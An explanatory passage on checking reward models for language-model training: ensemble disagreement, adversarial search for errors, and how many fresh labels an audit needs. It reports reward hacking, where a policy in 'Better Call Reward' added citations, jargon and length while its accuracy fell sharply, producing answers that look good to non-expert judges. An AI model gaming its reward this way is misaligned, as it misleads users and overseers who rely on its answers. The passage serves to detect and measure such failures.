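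A developer can train an ensemble of reward models on different data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. Measuring this disagreement requires no labels. A pessimistic ensemble gives each response the lowest of the models' scores. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one. When the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, using either the average or the lowest score came close to the results of pooling all the labels.

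Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, measured how well disagreement among preference models predicts their errors. They trained five models on separate parts of UltraFeedback, relabelled by an AI model, and tested them on 37,614 new comparisons. The ensemble was wrong on 24.3% of the comparisons overall and on 40.6% of the tenth where the models disagreed most. It was still wrong on 8% of the tenth where they disagreed least.

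Two language models were then trained to search for the ensemble's weaknesses. One wrote responses meant to make the ensemble's members agree, and the other wrote alternatives meant to make them disagree. Of the resulting pairs, 9.6% both produced high disagreement and were ordered wrongly by the ensemble, compared with 4.4% for versions of the models without this training.

This search finds more errors per generated pair, but it may not find more per human label. About 30% of its high-disagreement pairs were errors, compared with about 44% of the untrained models' high-disagreement pairs and 34% of all their pairs. Generating text costs less than human labelling, so a developer might do better to sample many pairs from untrained models and send those with the most disagreement to annotators. The trained search was more competitive on errors where the AI judge had a clear preference. Formenti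 and colleagues haven't yet tested whether correcting the errors it finds makes a reward model harder to exploit.

### How many fresh labels a check needs

A check after optimisation should use a random sample of prompts from the intended use and responses from the final policy. With 738 independent comparisons, the developer can again estimate, to within five percentage points, how often the reward model orders pairs correctly. Testing whether the optimised policy is better than the starting one requires about 785 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

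Preference tests also count ordinary disagreement between people as error, so measuring serious failures requires a different kind of label. Annotators should judge whether a response has a specific fault, such as dangerous advice or an invented source.

If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in m independent checks is (1 − f)^m. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on f, 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is close to ln(20)/m, or about 3/m. The limit is about 1% with no failures in 300 checks and about 0.1% with none in 3,000. One failure raises it to about 4.7/m, and two raise it to about 6.3/m.

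Fresh labels on the responses that best-of-n selects are much more efficient than labels on the old responses. Showing that at most 5% of best-of-16 picks are failures takes about 60 checks of those picks, with no failures found. The failure rate among the picks can be up to 16 times the rate among ordinary responses, so a developer who checked only ordinary responses would need 960 checks with no failures. For best-of-256, the developer would need over 15,000.

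Each result applies only to the policy that people checked. A developer who audits four successive policies and wants all four limits to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence should use 4.4/m instead of 3/m.

An audit that finds no errors can still miss rare, severe ones. If a policy gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 responses, 300 checks have a 97% chance of missing it, yet a service with a million responses a day would give such advice about 100 times daily. It takes about 30,000 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Developers can look for these failures with fewer checks by testing risky prompts and responses that the ensemble's models score very differently. This targeted search can prove that a problem exists, but it can't put an upper limit on how often the problem occurs, even if it finds no failures.

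The 3/m rule also assumes that annotators recognise every failure. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 6/m, and optimisation may produce the responses that are hardest to judge. By the end of training in *Better Call Reward*, the model's answers had more citations, more legal jargon and 86 more words on average, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples had dropped by 43 points. An annotator without legal training might have preferred these answers to the earlier ones.

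Independent evidence of what happened is therefore better than another opinion on how good a response looks. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a similar problem in robotics, where neither the reward model's overall accuracy nor the policy's success rate after optimisation showed whether the robot had learned to act on the wrong object. It recommends testing reward models on specific plausible failures and monitoring training with measurements that don't depend on the reward. For a language model, a developer could run the code it writes or look up the sources it cites.
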